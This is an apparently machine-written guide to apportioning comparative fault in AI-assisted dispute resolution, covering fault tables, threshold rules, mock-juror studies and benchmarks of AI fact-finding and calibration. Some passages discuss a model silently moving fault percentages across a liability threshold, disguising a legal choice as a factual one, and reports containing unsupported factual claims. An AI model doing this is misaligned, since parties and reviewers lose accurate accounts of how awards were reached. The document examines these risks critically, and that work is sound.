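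Edelman complains that juries get almost no guidance on turning such considerations into numbers, and offers two measures. The absolute measure compares how far each party fell short of reasonable care on a common scale, such as dollars. The relative measure first divides each party's shortfall by the care that party owed. Suppose two neighbours are responsible for a retaining wall. One should have spent $10,000 on it but spent $5,000, and the other should have spent $1,000 but spent nothing. On the absolute measure, the first neighbour bears 83% of the fault ($5,000 of a $6,000 total shortfall). On the relative measure, the first neighbour fell short by 50% and the second by 100%, so the first bears 33% of the fault (50 out of 150).

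Edelman would use the absolute measure where one party's care can replace the other's, as when both spend money on the same wall, and the relative measure where each party's care makes the other's more effective. A bicycle light and a driver's glance can't be measured on a common scale, so only the relative measure is available. But its result depends on how the duty is described. The cyclist failed completely if the duty was to have a light, but perhaps only slightly if it was to ride carefully. The measures are useful mainly because using them requires an adjudicator to state what each party should have done.

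The order of the questions helps too, and an AI system can follow the order in a verdict form approved in Colorado. The jury first decides whether each party was negligent and whether that negligence caused the harm, and only then divides the fault. It sets the total loss in a separate answer.

### Fixed fault tables

Some insurers and courts start from a published table. In Ontario, Canada, car insurers settling claims for vehicle damage must follow the Fault Determination Rules, a regulation that assigns percentages of fault for common types of collision. For example, if one car turns left into the path of an oncoming car, the turning driver is 100% at fault. Fault under the rules does not depend on the weather, road conditions or visibility. The rules do not bind a court that later hears an injury claim.

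Japan's tables leave more room for the circumstances. Judges of the Tokyo District Court's traffic division compiled a guide that lawyers and insurers across the country use. It gives a starting split of fault for each type of accident and a list of adjustments. If a car turns across the path of an oncoming car and both have a green light, the turning driver starts with 80% of the fault. Failing to signal adds ten points. If the oncoming driver was well over the speed limit, ten or twenty points shift to that driver.

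One argument for a table is that people divide fault inconsistently. Nguyen and colleagues found that mock jurors seldom assigned two parties similar shares of fault, even after giving identical answers about the two parties' conduct. A table also makes settlement easier, because both drivers can look up the likely result, and it prevents a party's occupation from affecting the split.

Fixed rules fit individual cases less well. A rule that ignores visibility cannot account for an unlit bicycle at dusk, though Ontario's rules for collisions between cars would not cover the cyclist anyway. A table can also preserve an old mistake in thousands of cases, whereas a bad decision by one judge affects one pair of drivers. Tables still require someone to find the facts. Somebody must decide whether a driver signalled before applying Japan's ten points for failing to signal.

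A starting split with listed adjustments is probably the best compromise for an AI system that handles many similar disputes. The system would state the starting split and each adjustment, and connect each adjustment to a finding. If a case had an unusual feature not on the list, the system could depart from the list, but it would have to say so, and a person could check whether such departures favour one kind of party.

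### Why the facts come before the percentages

In the cyclist's case, there is a 60% chance that her share of the fault is 30% and a 40% chance that it is 80%. A system could take a shortcut and average these shares before applying the law, which gives 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%. The table compares this shortcut with two other approaches.

| Rule | Find "no signal", then apply the rule | Average the fault, then apply the rule | Apply the rule to each version, then weight |
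|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative negligence | $7,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Modified, bar at 50% | $7,000 | $0 | $4,200 |
| Modified, bar above 50% | $7,000 | $5,000 | $4,200 |

Under the pure rule, averaging the fault percentages first gives the same result as averaging the awards, because each extra point of fault reduces the cyclist's award by $100. The order matters under the modified rules because they bar recovery above a certain level of fault. Both give nothing to a cyclist who is 80% at fault, so averaging the awards gives 0.6 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $0 = $4,200. Averaging the fault first gives exactly 50%, which results in $5,000 if the rule allows recovery at that level and $0 if it doesn't.

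The shortcut also makes the award far too sensitive to small changes in probability. If the probability that the driver did not signal were 61% instead of 60%, the cyclist's average share of fault would be 49.5%, and under a rule that bars recovery at 50% fault, her award would jump from nothing to $5,050. Weighting the awards in the two outcomes by their probabilities would raise her award by only $70.

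A more basic objection is that a finding of 50% fault would be false on either version of events, since the cyclist was 30% at fault on one and 80% on the other. The adjudicator must therefore decide what happened before dividing fault. An adjudicator who finds that there was no signal awards $7,000 under any of the comparative rules. A system that recommends a settlement can still weight the outcomes, but only after working out the award on each version.

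Averaging is less objectionable when the facts are settled and only the division of fault is in doubt. If three arbitrators agree on what happened but put the cyclist's share of fault at 25%, 30% and 35%, it is sensible to combine their views by averaging them to 30%.

A bar also changes some of the advice given under the pure rule. The fair settlement in the cyclist's case falls from $5,000 to $4,200. If the pedestrian withdrew her statement and the evidence were evenly balanced, the cyclist would fail to meet the burden of proof and receive nothing instead of $2,000. The driver could no longer pay an undisputed $2,000 while the parties argued about the rest, because a driver who signalled would owe nothing. Whether the driver signalled now changes the award by $7,000 instead of $5,000, so there is more reason to pay for footage.

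### When one of those at fault cannot pay

Suppose a van had parked illegally on the corner and blocked the view. The adjudicator finds that the driver did not signal and assigns 50% of the fault to the driver, 20% to the van's owner and 30% to the cyclist. The cyclist should receive $7,000, but the van's owner has no insurance or money.

Under several liability, each respondent pays only their own share. The driver pays $5,000, and the cyclist loses the other $2,000. Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can collect the full $7,000 from the driver, who may then seek $2,000 from the van's owner but will not recover it. The fault percentages are the same in both cases, but the rule determines who bears the loss when a respondent cannot pay.

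Some states divide the missing share among everyone else at fault, including the claimant. In the California case *Ambriz v Kress* (1983), the claimant was 20% at fault and a solvent defendant 10%, so the court split an insolvent defendant's share between them two to one. In the example, the driver and the cyclist would split the missing $2,000 in the ratio 50 to 30. The driver would pay $1,250 of it, for a total of $6,250, and the cyclist would bear the other $750.

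Joint and several liability protects injured people, but it can be harsh on a respondent who did little wrong. A company 1% at fault might have to pay nearly all of a large loss because the main wrongdoer is bankrupt. Many states therefore apply it only above a threshold of fault. The Iowa Code's *Joint and several liability* (2011) limits it to respondents with at least 50% of the fault, and to economic losses such as medical bills. If the cyclist's whole loss were economic, a driver at 50% could have to pay her $7,000, while a driver at 49% would pay $4,900.

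How the adjudicator groups the parties can matter as much as the share of fault each receives. In *Spencer v Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. Neither share alone reached the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. The court added them because an employer answers for an employee's negligence, and the 64% total reached the threshold. Minnesota, unlike Iowa, compares the claimant with each respondent separately, so the cyclist, at 30%, could not recover there from the van's owner, at 20%.

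An AI system should therefore ask early who else may have contributed. It should not assign a share of fault to an absent van owner as though the owner had given an account, because under several liability any share assigned to an absent party reduces the claimant's award.

### Mock jurors and a party that cannot be at fault

An AI system that contributes to a harm is somewhat like the insolvent van owner, because the law does not treat it as a person and it cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues tested where its share of the blame goes by having 199 mock jurors each judge two of four stories in three phases.

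In the first phase, jurors could divide the fault among the victim, the user of the AI system, the company that deployed it and the system itself. Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36.3%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one. In the second phase, the researchers explained that the system was not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

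In one story, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. Three jurors gave identical answers at first, but their later answers differed.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | Excluded |
| Second juror, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | Excluded |
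| Third juror, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | Excluded |

The first juror moved all of the system's fault to the company that deployed it. The second divided that fault among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third increased the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the company's.

Of the 97 answers in which jurors had blamed the AI system, 71 (73%) moved some of the system's share to the victim, the user or both, instead of giving it all to the deployer. That figure somewhat overstates the shift, because it includes jurors like the second, who only rescaled the remaining shares in proportion. Compared with proportional rescaling, fault shifted to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Whether the deployer ought to take over the system's whole share is a separate question. An employer is liable for an employee's whole share, and Nguyen and colleagues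 discuss treating AI systems the same way but don't commit to it.

Whoever designs the form should decide who can bear fault before asking for percentages. If a platform's software contributed to a dispute between a buyer and a seller, but the form has no line for the platform, part of the platform's fault may be assigned to the buyer or the seller.

### Telling jurors what their percentages will do

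In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues told some of the jurors about a rule with a threshold: contributory negligence, a bar at 50%, or one of two forms of joint and several liability. The others learned only about rules without thresholds. All the jurors then divided the fault again, this time using a calculator that showed what each party would pay.

Jurors who knew about a threshold moved across it in 10 of 258 answers (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. Nine of the ten moves helped the victim. None of the four rules had an effect distinguishable from chance on its own, but together they raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

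The jurors' explanations are more worrying than the numbers. One juror cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the bar, and gave essentially the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, exactly the threshold for making the deployer liable for the user's share as well, on the assumption that the deployer had promised to keep the manuscript safe, a promise that was not in the story. None of the jurors whose figures crossed a threshold cited the rule as a reason.

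Real juries seem to respond much more. Best and Donohue compared 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005, 388 of them in pure states and 435 in states with a bar above 50%.

| Claimant's share of fault | Pure states | States with a bar above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

In the study, juries in states with a bar were 21.5 percentage points less likely to assign the claimant more than 50% of the fault, after adjusting for the type of case and the parties. Most of these juries knew about the bar, since nearly all of those states require or allow the judge to explain it.

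Some of the gap must come from claimants who expect to be found mostly at fault and so do not sue where a bar would leave them with nothing. Their absence can also explain part of the surplus just below the bar, because removing cases from the top of a distribution raises every other percentage. Best and Donohue argue that it cannot explain the surplus. If the pure states had lost enough cases above 50% to match the others, findings from 40% to 50% would have risen from 28.1% of the total to about 33%. The actual figure in states with a bar was 40.4%, so more than half of the surplus remains, in the range where a sympathetic jury would put a claimant's fault to preserve some recovery.

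The two studies are compatible. Best and Donohue compared different juries in different states, so they cannot rule out other causes, while Nguyen and colleagues assigned the rules at random. But many of the mock jurors had no reason to move the victim's share of fault across a threshold. Only 14 of the 58 answers in the contributory negligence group initially put that share between 1% and 20%, the range the researchers thought most likely to tempt a juror to do so. The mock jurors also decided alone, heard no lawyers and never saw an injured person. Perhaps most importantly, they had already written down their percentages twice, and the survey reminded them of their earlier answers, whereas a real jury usually learns the rule before it settles on any number.

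### What to tell an AI system about the consequences

Neither study tested an AI system, and a language model may respond to a threshold more or less than a juror does. The safer design separates dividing fault from calculating the payment. The model receives the facts as found and the two Restatement factors, and returns percentages of fault with reasons. Ordinary software then applies the state's rule to those percentages. The percentages stay on record so any later change is visible.

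American courts have long disagreed about whether to tell juries the legal effect of the fault percentages they assign. *The Rise and Fall and Perhaps Rise Again of the "Blindfold Rule"*, by Leibman, Bennett and Fetter, traces the practice of withholding this information to Wisconsin, which adopted modified comparative negligence in 1931. Iowa requires judges to explain the effect of the percentages. New Jersey's highest court favoured informing juries partly because they might otherwise act on a mistaken idea of the law. Best and Donohue go further and regard the juries' adjustments as a sign that the public finds the bar unfair.

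That defence does not apply to software. A jury drawn from the community may have some claim to soften a harsh rule, but nobody has given an AI system that authority, and a model that changed 52% to 49% without disclosing it would be presenting a legal decision as a factual one. Mistaken ideas of the law are still a concern, however. A model can often infer the state from a street name in the file, and its training may have covered that state's rule, so leaving the rule out of the prompt does not guarantee that it won't affect the percentages.

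A designer can test for this by running the same file twice, once with California's pure rule and once with Colorado's 50% bar. The claimant's share of fault should be the same in both, apart from normal variation between runs. Reading the model's reasons would be a weaker check, because the jurors who crossed a line often gave a plausible new argument about the facts.

The parties should see everything, including the rule and the payment, because they need it to decide whether to settle or object. A human who reviews the award should also see everything, but preferably after recording their own view of the percentages. If repeated runs put the claimant on both sides of a threshold, a person should decide the division, since a point or two of random variation would otherwise determine whether she receives half her loss or nothing.

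### Equal splits

In pure comparative fault states, where 50% has no special legal effect, juries still chose exactly 50% in 16.0% of cases, more often than all the figures from 40% to 49% combined. Some of those cases were no doubt evenly balanced, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

An adjudicator may find the parties equally at fault after comparing what they did, as the majority did in *Jackson v Murray*. An equal split chosen merely because the comparison seemed too difficult is false balance. One way to tell the two apart is to change a fact, for example by supposing that the driver had also been speeding. An adjudicator that has compared the parties' conduct should be able to say how far the split would move, and a model that still answers 50/50 has probably not made the comparison.

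An equal split can also serve as an openly acknowledged default when nobody can establish the facts. When two cars collide at traffic lights in Ontario and nobody can show which driver ran the red light, the Fault Determination Rules make each driver 50% at fault. If only one driver ran it, the true division is probably closer to 100 and 0, so the equal split is wrong in almost every individual case. It is still defensible between insurers, who handle so many of these collisions that the errors largely cancel out. It is much harder on a careful driver who has one such accident in a lifetime and is left with a finding of fault.

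A system that splits fault equally because it cannot establish the facts should say so. If it tells two drivers, "We could not establish who had the green light, and the rule in that case is an equal split," either driver has a reason to look for a witness. A system that instead tells them "Both drivers were equally at fault" may be blaming one of them for something that driver did not do.

In the ten states that bar recovery by a claimant who is at least 50% at fault, an equal split leaves the claimant with nothing. An adjudicator who picks 50% there to avoid taking sides therefore decides for the respondent.

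## Measuring how accurately AI systems find facts and divide fault

A system can take every question in the right order and still answer them wrongly. To measure how often this happens, a tester needs cases with known answers. A contested fact, such as whether a driver signalled, has a true answer even if nobody could prove it at the time. But testers can only compare a division of fault with the judgement of careful people, who often disagree. Most published tests do not show that disagreement, so their scores look more reliable than they are.

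### Fault percentages from dashcam videos

The most direct test is in *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tamura and Shin, 2026). Tamura and Shin used accident videos filmed from inside one of the vehicles and asked models to divide the fault between that vehicle and the other party. In the main version, the models received ten frames from each video and written notes on the scene, the cause of the accident and how to prevent it. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 without special training and Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model from Alibaba, after training it on examples.

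| Model and input | Average error | Within 10 points | Named the main culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, frames and notes | 12.1 points | 79.1% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5, text only | 24.9 points | 45.1% | 62.6% |
| Trained small model, frames and notes | 4.9 points | 90.1% | 96.7% |
| Trained small model, text only | 35.1 points | 51.6% | 59.3% |

Tamura and Shin conclude that the frames carry information about fault that a description cannot replace. That is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much the frames matter, because the text-only version left out the notes on the cause as well as the frames, leaving only the description of the scene. Still, a dispute system with two written accounts and no footage is closer to the text-only version, in which GPT-5 named the wrong main culprit in more than a third of cases. Always blaming the filming vehicle would have been right in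 about half of cases.

GPT-5's average error was 12.1 points, but the size of its errors varied widely. It matched the reference percentage exactly in 38.5% of cases and came within 20 points in 86.8%. For the average to reach 12.1, the remaining 13.2% of its answers must have been off by at least 49 points on average. GPT-5 was therefore usually close, but it occasionally put most of the blame on the wrong party.

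The test also seems to have been small. Tamura and Shin do not state how many videos they used, but every percentage they report fits a set of 91. If they used 91, the 89.0% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

The trained model's results are harder to interpret because no human judged the videos. A language model assigned the fault percentages from frames of each video and the notes, and these percentages served as the correct answers for both training and testing, which makes the test circular. Suppose the labelling model put 70% of the fault on any driver who hit a cyclist, whether or not the bicycle had a light. The small model would learn to do the same on the test videos and get full marks, while GPT-5 would lose marks each time it took a missing light into account.

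A low error therefore shows that the small model imitates its teacher well. Checking whether the teacher was right would require comparing its labels with the judgements of human experts, as Tamura and Shin recommend. They also warn against using the system for legal or insurance decisions. Some of GPT-5's 12.1 points of error may likewise come from the labelling model's mistakes.

### Two systems built for traffic accidents

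In *AITP*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had three human annotators label each of 6,254 videos as showing one party mainly at fault, two parties equally at fault, or no accident. A party with more than 70% of the fault counted as mainly at fault, and shares of roughly 50 to 60% counted as equal. These categories are too coarse for comparative negligence, because shares of 75% and 95% get the same label and a split of 65 to 35 does not clearly fit any of them.

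AITP, the model that Zhou and Zhang trained, chose the right label for 72.2% of the accident videos. Four general-purpose models of roughly similar size scored between 6.4% and 33.8%, mainly because they kept answering that there had been no accident. For the same reason, they scored 97 to 99% on videos of ordinary driving. AITP made the opposite error in 18.8% of the ordinary videos, reporting an accident, often after a near miss. An overall average would hide both kinds of error. One general-purpose model averaged 58.8% across all the videos but labeled only a third of the accident videos correctly.

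*Traffic Accident Liability Determination* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes TrafficRAG, a system built from 1,584 cases. It turns a video into a written description and searches for relevant Chinese traffic laws and similar past cases. A language model then writes a report that includes each party's percentage of fault. These percentages differed from the reference answers by 5.48 points on average, compared with 7.31 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.74 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures can't be compared with GPT-5's 12.1 because the cases and reference answers were different.

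The more useful result came from removing parts of TrafficRAG.

| What the system could consult | Average error |
|---|---|
| Neither laws nor past cases | 31.81 points |
| Laws only | 23.58 points |
| Past cases only | 15.69 points |
| Both | 10.36 points |
| Both, keeping only laws and cases that fit each other | 5.48 points |

Past cases reduced the error about twice as much as laws did, which makes sense because statutes define who must give way but seldom set percentages of fault. This result supports starting from a table of typical splits. But 18.3% of the factual claims in TrafficRAG's reports had no support in the accident facts or the retrieved material. A tester should score the facts and the percentages separately, because a report can give a reasonable percentage and still describe the accident wrongly.

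### Insurance claims and domain names

For *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) collected 104 Indian car-insurance disputes and 351 internet domain-name disputes that people had already decided, then asked three models which party had the stronger case. The models were GPT-4o-mini and two small open ones, all now old.

The best method picked the winner in 80% of the insurance disputes, but always choosing the customer would have been right in 66%. In the domain-name disputes, the best score was 73%, and always choosing the complainant would have scored 67%. One model chose the complainant in all but two of the 351 disputes. Even the method that treated the two sides most evenly identified only 31% of the cases that respondents had won. Deployers should therefore ask for accuracy on each side's wins as well as total accuracy.

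Making the models rate every argument as strong or weak before choosing a party helped. On the insurance disputes, this raised one small model's accuracy from 44% to 77%. The models did much worse at predicting which of each party's demands the decision-maker had accepted. Their best score on the insurance disputes was 63%, compared with 60% for giving the same answer every time. This is discouraging for disputes in which both sides are partly right, since the outcome depends on which demands are accepted.

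Language models also helped to write this answer key. Three models summarised each insurance decision, and their majority vote set the winner recorded in the key, while GPT-4o-mini recorded which demands had succeeded. This is less circular than the dashcam test because the answers were in the published decisions, but any misreading by the models became an error in the key.

The models under test read summaries of the published decisions with the outcome removed. A judge normally writes up the facts after deciding whom to believe, so the summary may contain hints about the result that raw statements from a cyclist and a driver would not.

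### Language models and judges on the same case

There is much better evidence on how models apply the law once the facts are settled. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. In the case, a woman is badly injured in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. The judge has to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which caps damages for such losses at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which has no cap.

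Some participants decided the case under Wyoming's fixed rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others used South Dakota's test, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic, producing eight versions with known right answers.

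GPT-5 gave the right answer in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time. The judges were right 52% of the time. Sympathy for a party had no clear effect on the judges or the models. But the judges seemed to dislike the cap, which they applied in 31% of decisions when the law called for it in 46%.

The judges may not have been wrong so often. Posner and Saran think South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, so some of the supposed errors may have been legitimate judgements. Judges who avoided the cap may also have been trying to do justice to a disfigured woman. The judges had only 50 minutes, without the clerks and colleagues they would normally consult.

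An earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), compared GPT-4o with 31 federal judges on an appeal in a war crimes case. The judges were more lenient towards a sympathetic defendant, while GPT-4o followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. A larger study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), compared three models with lay people and legal professionals across about 50,000 decisions, but it too concerned the tension between following a rule and doing justice in the particular case.

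None of this tests whether a model can work out who is telling the truth. Participants in the car-accident experiment received an earlier judge's findings of fact. No experiment yet seems to have given judges and current models the same conflicting testimony in a case where the truth later came out. GPT-5's perfect score is some reassurance that a model would apply the right state's law to the cyclist's claim, but it is not evidence about whether the model would be right about the signal.

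### Revising a belief by the right amount

A system that estimates a 60% chance that the driver did not signal should update that estimate correctly when another witness comes forward. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In the simplest test, a model received the results of 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and after each flip gave the probability that the next would be heads. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the correct answer is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two. After 75 heads in 100 flips, that is 76 ÷ 102, or 74.5%. The models generally adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but the smaller ones often adjusted too little and the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. A model that adjusts too far might report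 85% after receiving the pedestrian's statement about the indicator, when the evidence supports only 60%.

In another test, models were given a person's film ratings and had to identify which of four types of viewer the person was, then predict the rating of one more film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. In one family of models, the gap between the predicted and the correct probabilities grew from 36.7 for the smallest model to 65.7 for the largest, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 100 a complete mismatch. Some gap was inevitable because the correct probabilities were based on more information than the models had. Even so, a model can apparently get better at inferring what explains the evidence while getting worse at using the evidence to make predictions.

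Samanta and colleagues also showed models 100 posts from the Reddit forum of private quarrels, one piece at a time. Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they were chatting with the poster than when they received the same events as neutral text. The gap was widest early on, and it narrowed for the larger models as the evidence against the poster arrived. This is another reason for a dispute system to wait for both accounts before estimating anything.

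All seven models belong to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are now old. Current models may be better calibrated, but that isn't a safe assumption, because larger models were more overconfident on some tasks in these tests.

### The contested cases that benchmarks leave out

An answer key needs one answer per case, which is hard to supply when people disagree. For *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) wrote 8,800 questions about how much responsibility or blame a person deserved for a bad outcome, with four possible answers from "no" to "high". Two experts in social psychology answered every question separately and agreed on 86.8% of them. Yu and colleagues then discarded the 1,161 questions on which the experts disagreed.

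The experts disagreed on 17.2% of the questions based on real quarrels but only 10.6% of those based on invented scenarios, so the filter removed a larger share of the questions that most resemble real disputes. Even on the questions that remained, the best of 32 models, xAI's Grok-4.3, matched the experts only 58.0% of the time. Many of the others were small or cheap models, so this is probably not the best that AI systems can do.

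Other researchers removed disagreement differently. Zhou and Zhang's annotators resolved their disagreements by discussing them with traffic safety specialists. Discussion can correct a careless mistake, but it can also turn a real two-to-one split into a label that looks unanimous. TrafficRAG's annotators verified, revised or excluded cases with unclear facts or weak legal support. Pawar and colleagues removed the 15% of insurance disputes that had no clear winner, which probably included many in which both sides had a valid argument.

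Each choice is understandable in a researcher who wants a clean score, but the score can mislead a deployer who treats it as a forecast. Parties can often settle a clear case themselves, so the cases that reach an adjudicator are likely to be the contested ones. Suppose a system is right in 95% of clear cases and 60% of contested ones. It would score 95% on a benchmark made only of clear cases, which would not reveal its lower accuracy on contested ones. If 70% of the deployer's disputes are contested, the system will be right in 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60%, or 70.5%, of them.

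Test designers can keep the hard cases, as Bi and colleagues did with the accident files that the official investigators had left undetermined. Without those files, they could not have shown that models decide cases they should leave undetermined.

### Twelve points near a liability threshold

An average error of 12 points may matter little or a great deal, depending on how close the claimant's share of fault is to a legal cutoff. If the cyclist's true share is 30% and a system assigns her 42%, she receives $5,800 of her $10,000 loss instead of $7,000. If her true share is 45% and the system assigns her 57%, she again loses $1,200 under pure comparative negligence, but in a state that bars recovery above 50%, she receives nothing instead of $5,500.

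The error can also favour her. If her true share is 55% and the system says 43%, she receives $5,700 when she should legally receive nothing. A 12-point error can put her on the wrong side of the 50% bar whenever her true share is between about 38% and 62%. A deployer in a state with such a bar should therefore report how often the system puts a claimant on the wrong side of it, alongside the average error.

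### Choosing the cases and the human deciders

Before letting a system influence live disputes, a deployer should test it on a sample drawn from everything the service receives, including cases with missing documents and cases that staff found hard. A few hundred cases are enough to start with. If a system is right in about 90% of cases, a test of 400 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. The cases should be unpublished, because published decisions may be in the model's training data.

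The best test cases for contested facts are disputes in which decisive evidence later turned up. The tester gives the system only what the parties first submitted, then compares its finding with that evidence. For example, if a shop's camera recorded whether a driver signalled, the system should see the parties' two statements but not the footage. Disputes with footage may differ somewhat from those without, but this method is far better than treating another model's opinion as the truth.

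Several experienced people should divide the fault in each case without discussing it or seeing the system's answer, and the tester should keep all their answers. Suppose five adjudicators put the cyclist's share at 20%, 25%, 30%, 30% and 45%. If the answer key contained only the average, 30%, the fifth adjudicator's answer would count as wrong.

The spread also provides a fair standard for the system. In this case, an adjudicator's answer is typically 7.5 points from the average of the other four. A system that answers 40% is 10 points away on the same measure, so it is further from the group than a typical member. Over several hundred cases, this comparison shows whether replacing an adjudicator with the system would make the results more erratic. If the adjudicators' answers fall on both sides of a liability threshold, the system should flag the case for human review, whatever percentage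 it produces.

### A calibration example

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 60% of the findings it gives a 60% probability should be true. To check this, the tester groups the findings by stated probability and counts how many in each group the hidden evidence confirmed. Suppose a test of 200 findings gives these results.

| Stated probability | Findings | Proved right | Actual rate |
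|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| 75% | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

Given its confidence levels, the system should have been right about 141 times (60 + 45 + 36). It was right 121 times, so it is overconfident. The bottom row is the most worrying, because reviewers are least likely to question findings made with 90% confidence, and a quarter of these were wrong.

The score of 52 in the top row could be bad luck, because even a perfectly calibrated system would score between about 50 and 70 on a group of 100 findings in 95 tests out of 100. The tester needs more cases before making a correction. If the true rate were 52%, the weighted settlement in the cyclist's case would fall from $5,000 to $4,600.

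A deployer can correct overconfidence by adjusting the system's stated confidence levels, for instance by treating "90%" as 75%. It should test the adjustment on new cases and retest it whenever the developer changes the model.

A system can be perfectly calibrated without separating strong claims from weak ones. If claimants are right in 60% of disputes, for example, a system that answers 60% every time is perfectly calibrated. A second measure accounts for this by averaging the squared difference between each finding's stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. The system that always answers 60% scores 0.24, while a system whose calibrated estimates are 90% in half the cases and 30% in the other half scores 0.15.

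### Repeated runs and paired cases

The tester should run every case several times with identical input. Posner and Saran cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked models which party should win a legal dispute and found that some gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions, even with randomness set to zero. The tester should report how often the finding changed and how often the fault percentages crossed a threshold.

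Agreement between runs is only a sign of stability. As Posner and Saran acknowledge, repeated runs are like asking one person the same question many times, and a model can be wrong in the same way every time.

Pairs of cases that differ in one relevant fact can expose that kind of error. In the cyclist's case, changing only whether the driver signalled should raise her share of fault from about 30% to about 80%. Adding bright street lamps should lower it. The human deciders can also judge both versions, which shows the tester roughly how much the share should change and in which direction. These pairs complement the label-swap test, in which the answer should stay the same.

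*Silicon Formalism* gives an example of what such pairs can reveal. GPT-4.1 followed South Dakota's standard every time and Wyoming's rule never, so it followed the law in 50% of its runs. It was apparently applying the law of the state where both parties lived, whichever legal test it had been told to use. The overall score could not have distinguished this consistent mistake from random answers, which would need a different remedy.

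### Credit for declining to decide

Ordinary accuracy scoring rewards a system for guessing, because a refusal to decide never counts as correct. The sample should therefore include cases that the human deciders agree the evidence cannot settle, and the scoring should penalize a wrong finding more than a refusal.

One simple scoring scheme gives one point for a correct finding, zero for declining and minus three for a wrong or unsupported finding. Deciding then scores better on average than declining only if the system is more than 75% likely to be right. A deployer that considers wrong findings less harmful can choose a smaller penalty.

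Suppose the sample has 70 cases that the evidence settles and 30 that it does not.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Settled cases decided correctly | 63 | 48 |
| Settled cases decided wrongly | 7 | 2 |
| Settled cases declined | 0 | 20 |
| Unsettled cases decided anyway | 30 | 5 |
| Unsettled cases declined | 0 | 25 |
| Accuracy on the settled cases | 90% | 69% |
| Score with the penalty | −48 | 27 |

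System A, which never declines a case, would score higher than System B on a benchmark that left out the unsettled cases. System B is the safer choice if a person is available to decide the 45 cases it declines. The tester should publish the separate counts as well as the score, because a system that declined every case would score zero, which is still higher than System A's score.

When a system declines to decide a dispute, somebody still has to look for more evidence or apply the burden of proof, so the deployer should count that work when it compares the two systems.

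## Mediating a settlement without a finding of blame

The parties can still settle a dispute that an adjudicator would find hard to decide, because a settlement doesn't require anyone to choose a version of the facts, as a ruling does. They only need terms that both sides prefer to continuing the dispute. The driver can pay the cyclist $5,000 without admitting fault, even if they still disagree about whether the indicator was flashing.

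A mediator has to consider what happened at the junction because it affects what each side could expect from a tribunal. The mediator also has to consider what each side wants. The cyclist may need a working bicycle by Monday, while the driver may mostly want the matter closed. A fast payment would suit both, and they can arrange it without establishing whether the driver signalled.

### Facilitating the talk or evaluating the case

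A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk and leaves them to judge the merits. An evaluative mediator also gives opinions, for example on how a court would probably rule, or suggests terms. Many mediators do both. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) used a list of thirteen interventions from Canada's Department of Justice. Most are facilitative, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information or suggesting a break. Two come closer to evaluation: helping the parties judge their alternatives to a settlement realistically, and proposing solutions.

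In the cyclist's case, a facilitative mediator might ask each party to describe the last few seconds before the turn while the other listens. An evaluative mediator might tell both parties that a tribunal would probably find there was no signal. A mediator can also suggest a trade without taking a view on the merits, such as a smaller sum in return for payment within a week.

An AI system has to understand what the parties want before it can suggest a trade. To forecast a ruling, it also has to weigh conflicting evidence, and there is much less proof that models do this well. It is therefore safer to start with facilitation and offer a forecast only if both parties ask for one.

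### The settlement range

The economic model in *AI and the law* (2024) compares a settlement with the expected result of going to trial. The claimant gains from any settlement above her expected award minus her costs, and the respondent gains from any settlement below the expected award plus the respondent's own costs. The sums between these two limits form the settlement range.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a tribunal would find "no signal", and that continuing the case would cost each side $1,500, which neither could recover. The expected award is then $5,000, the same weighted average as before. After costs, the cyclist would keep $3,500 on average and the driver would lose $6,500, so a settlement anywhere between those amounts would suit both. The range is $3,000 wide because settling saves each side $1,500 in costs.

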